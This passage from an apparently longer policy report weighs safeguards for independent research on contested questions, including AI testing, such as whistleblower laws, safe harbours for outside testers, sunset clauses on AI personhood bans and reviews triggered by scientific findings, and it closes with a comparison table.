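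Congress has more power than the courts here, since it can set budgets and forbid particular changes. It rejected most of the proposed cuts for 2026 and temporarily blocked the White House's grant rules. But it cannot easily make an unwilling administration spend the money. Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds* (2026) reported in October that the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, had found that the administration had broken the law. The office can publish such findings and sue over them, but it can't release the money itself.

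Grawert (2026), in *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding*, argues that arbitrary cuts have destabilised American science and could set it back decades. Court victories don't undo this damage, because people planning a career respond to the risk of losing a grant as well as to actual losses. The protection also depends on who holds power. In 1996 the threat to gun research came from Congress, and a court would have had little basis for blocking a rider that Congress was entitled to pass.

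In AI research, these rulings protect only researchers with government grants, not those funded by foundations or AI companies.

### Protection for employees and outside testers

Whistleblower laws try to make it safer for staff to report what their employer would prefer to hide. Since January 2026, a California law has barred the largest AI developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger to public safety. The companies must also provide an anonymous way to report problems internally. The European rules that protect whistleblowers in other industries have also covered breaches of the EU's AI law since August 2026.

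The California law mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and the danger has to be catastrophic, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR. The law would therefore probably not have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed after their contact with METR, even if their account is entirely right. An economist whose employer suppresses a paper about lost jobs would not have a claim under it either.

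Both laws are too new to have much of a record. Research on corporate fraud suggests that protection against dismissal may not be enough. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care and 14 percent in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large. Such rewards would be hard to copy for AI safety, because preventing an accident produces no money to share.

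Outside testers face different risks. A company can close their accounts, as Midjourney closed Reid Southen's, or sue them. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to ban or sue people who test systems in good faith and responsibly report what they find.

For years, many software companies have invited strangers to look for flaws and promised not to sue them. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, though the policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. Some AI companies have made similar promises about their own systems, but mainly for security flaws, so a researcher who finds that a chatbot gives racist advice or copies films may not be covered.

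A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Legislators could require large developers to make the promise and have an independent body decide which testers were acting in good faith. Developers would reasonably object if criminals could claim to be researchers, so testers would need to register or report their findings within a set time.

### Keeping a question open in law

None of the state laws that deny AI systems legal personhood has an expiry date. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have included a ten-year sunset clause, which would make the ban lapse unless legislators renewed it. At a minimum, he wants an automatic review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science of AI minds has materially changed. The ban would stay in force in the meantime, so legislators worried about liability would lose nothing for now.

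Sunset clauses force a vote but don't ensure that anyone looks at the evidence. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years and ordered a study of the effects. The researchers concluded that any effect on gun violence was likely to be small and hard to measure, partly because so many of the weapons and magazines were still in circulation. Congress let the ban lapse in 2004 without seriously trying to resolve the question. The Dickey Amendment on gun research is a stronger example, because it expires every year with the spending law that contains it, and Congress has renewed it every year since 1996.

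Reviews triggered by scientific findings have a better record. In 1991 Congress ordered regular National Academies reviews of the health effects of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam. When a review linked the herbicide to a disease, the government had a deadline to decide whether to compensate veterans who had it. The reviews led the government to cover type 2 diabetes in 2001, and Parkinson's disease and a common form of heart disease in 2010. But officials later delayed decisions on other conditions, including bladder cancer, for years, and Congress had to add them itself in 2021.

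The deadline seems to have been the useful part. A state could copy it for AI by requiring its legislature to hold a hearing within a year of a new finding. The state would also need to decide who can request a review and who pays for it, since a government that controls both can avoid an unwelcome finding by never requesting a review.

Rost's other model is Britain's Animal Sentience Committee, which he describes as a way to advise Parliament as the science develops instead of legislating which species qualify. But the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 does list the animals it covers, namely all vertebrates other than humans, plus octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Ministers can add other invertebrates.

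The committee reports on whether ministers properly considered a policy's effects on animal welfare. Ministers must reply to Parliament within three months, but they don't have to change the policy. The committee's reports have dealt with how the government makes particular decisions, not with which creatures can feel. The committee is a useful check on ministers, but it is poor evidence that a standing committee can keep a scientific question open.

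The better British precedent predates the committee. The original bill covered only vertebrates. The government commissioned a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch to review more than 300 studies of octopuses, crabs and similar animals. The team found strong evidence that these animals are sentient, and the government added them to the bill in 2021. Ministers had asked an open question and acted on an answer that created new obligations. Acting on it was easier because the act imposed no direct duties on the fishing industry. A finding that an AI system might be conscious could cost the companies concerned much more.

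### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Strength of evidence | Present use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's-length funding by opposed sponsors | Sponsors choosing researchers or burying results | Moderate: one institute with a long record, no controlled comparison | No equivalent with guaranteed access to models |
| Preregistration | Hidden failures and switched outcomes | Fairly strong in medicine, though the size of the effect is uncertain | Voluntary and uncommon |
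| Adversarial collaboration | Changing the test after seeing the result | Limited: clearer facts, few changed minds | A few attempts |
| Disclosure | Hidden interests | Mixed: informs some readers, can worsen advice | Common but incomplete |
| Court rulings and spending laws | Political cancellation of grants | Moderate for existing grants, weak for new applications | Government-funded research only |
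| Whistleblower laws | Punishing staff who report dangers | Moderate in other industries, untested in AI | California and the EU, with narrow coverage |
| Safe harbours for testers | Bans and lawsuits | Limited: long use in computer security, little measurement | Voluntary promises, mostly about security flaws |
| Sunset clauses | Permanent legal answers to open questions | Weak: legislators often renew or drop laws without weighing evidence | Absent from the state personhood bans |
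| Reviews set off by scientific findings | Ignoring new evidence | Moderate: worked for Agent Orange while officials met deadlines | Proposed only |
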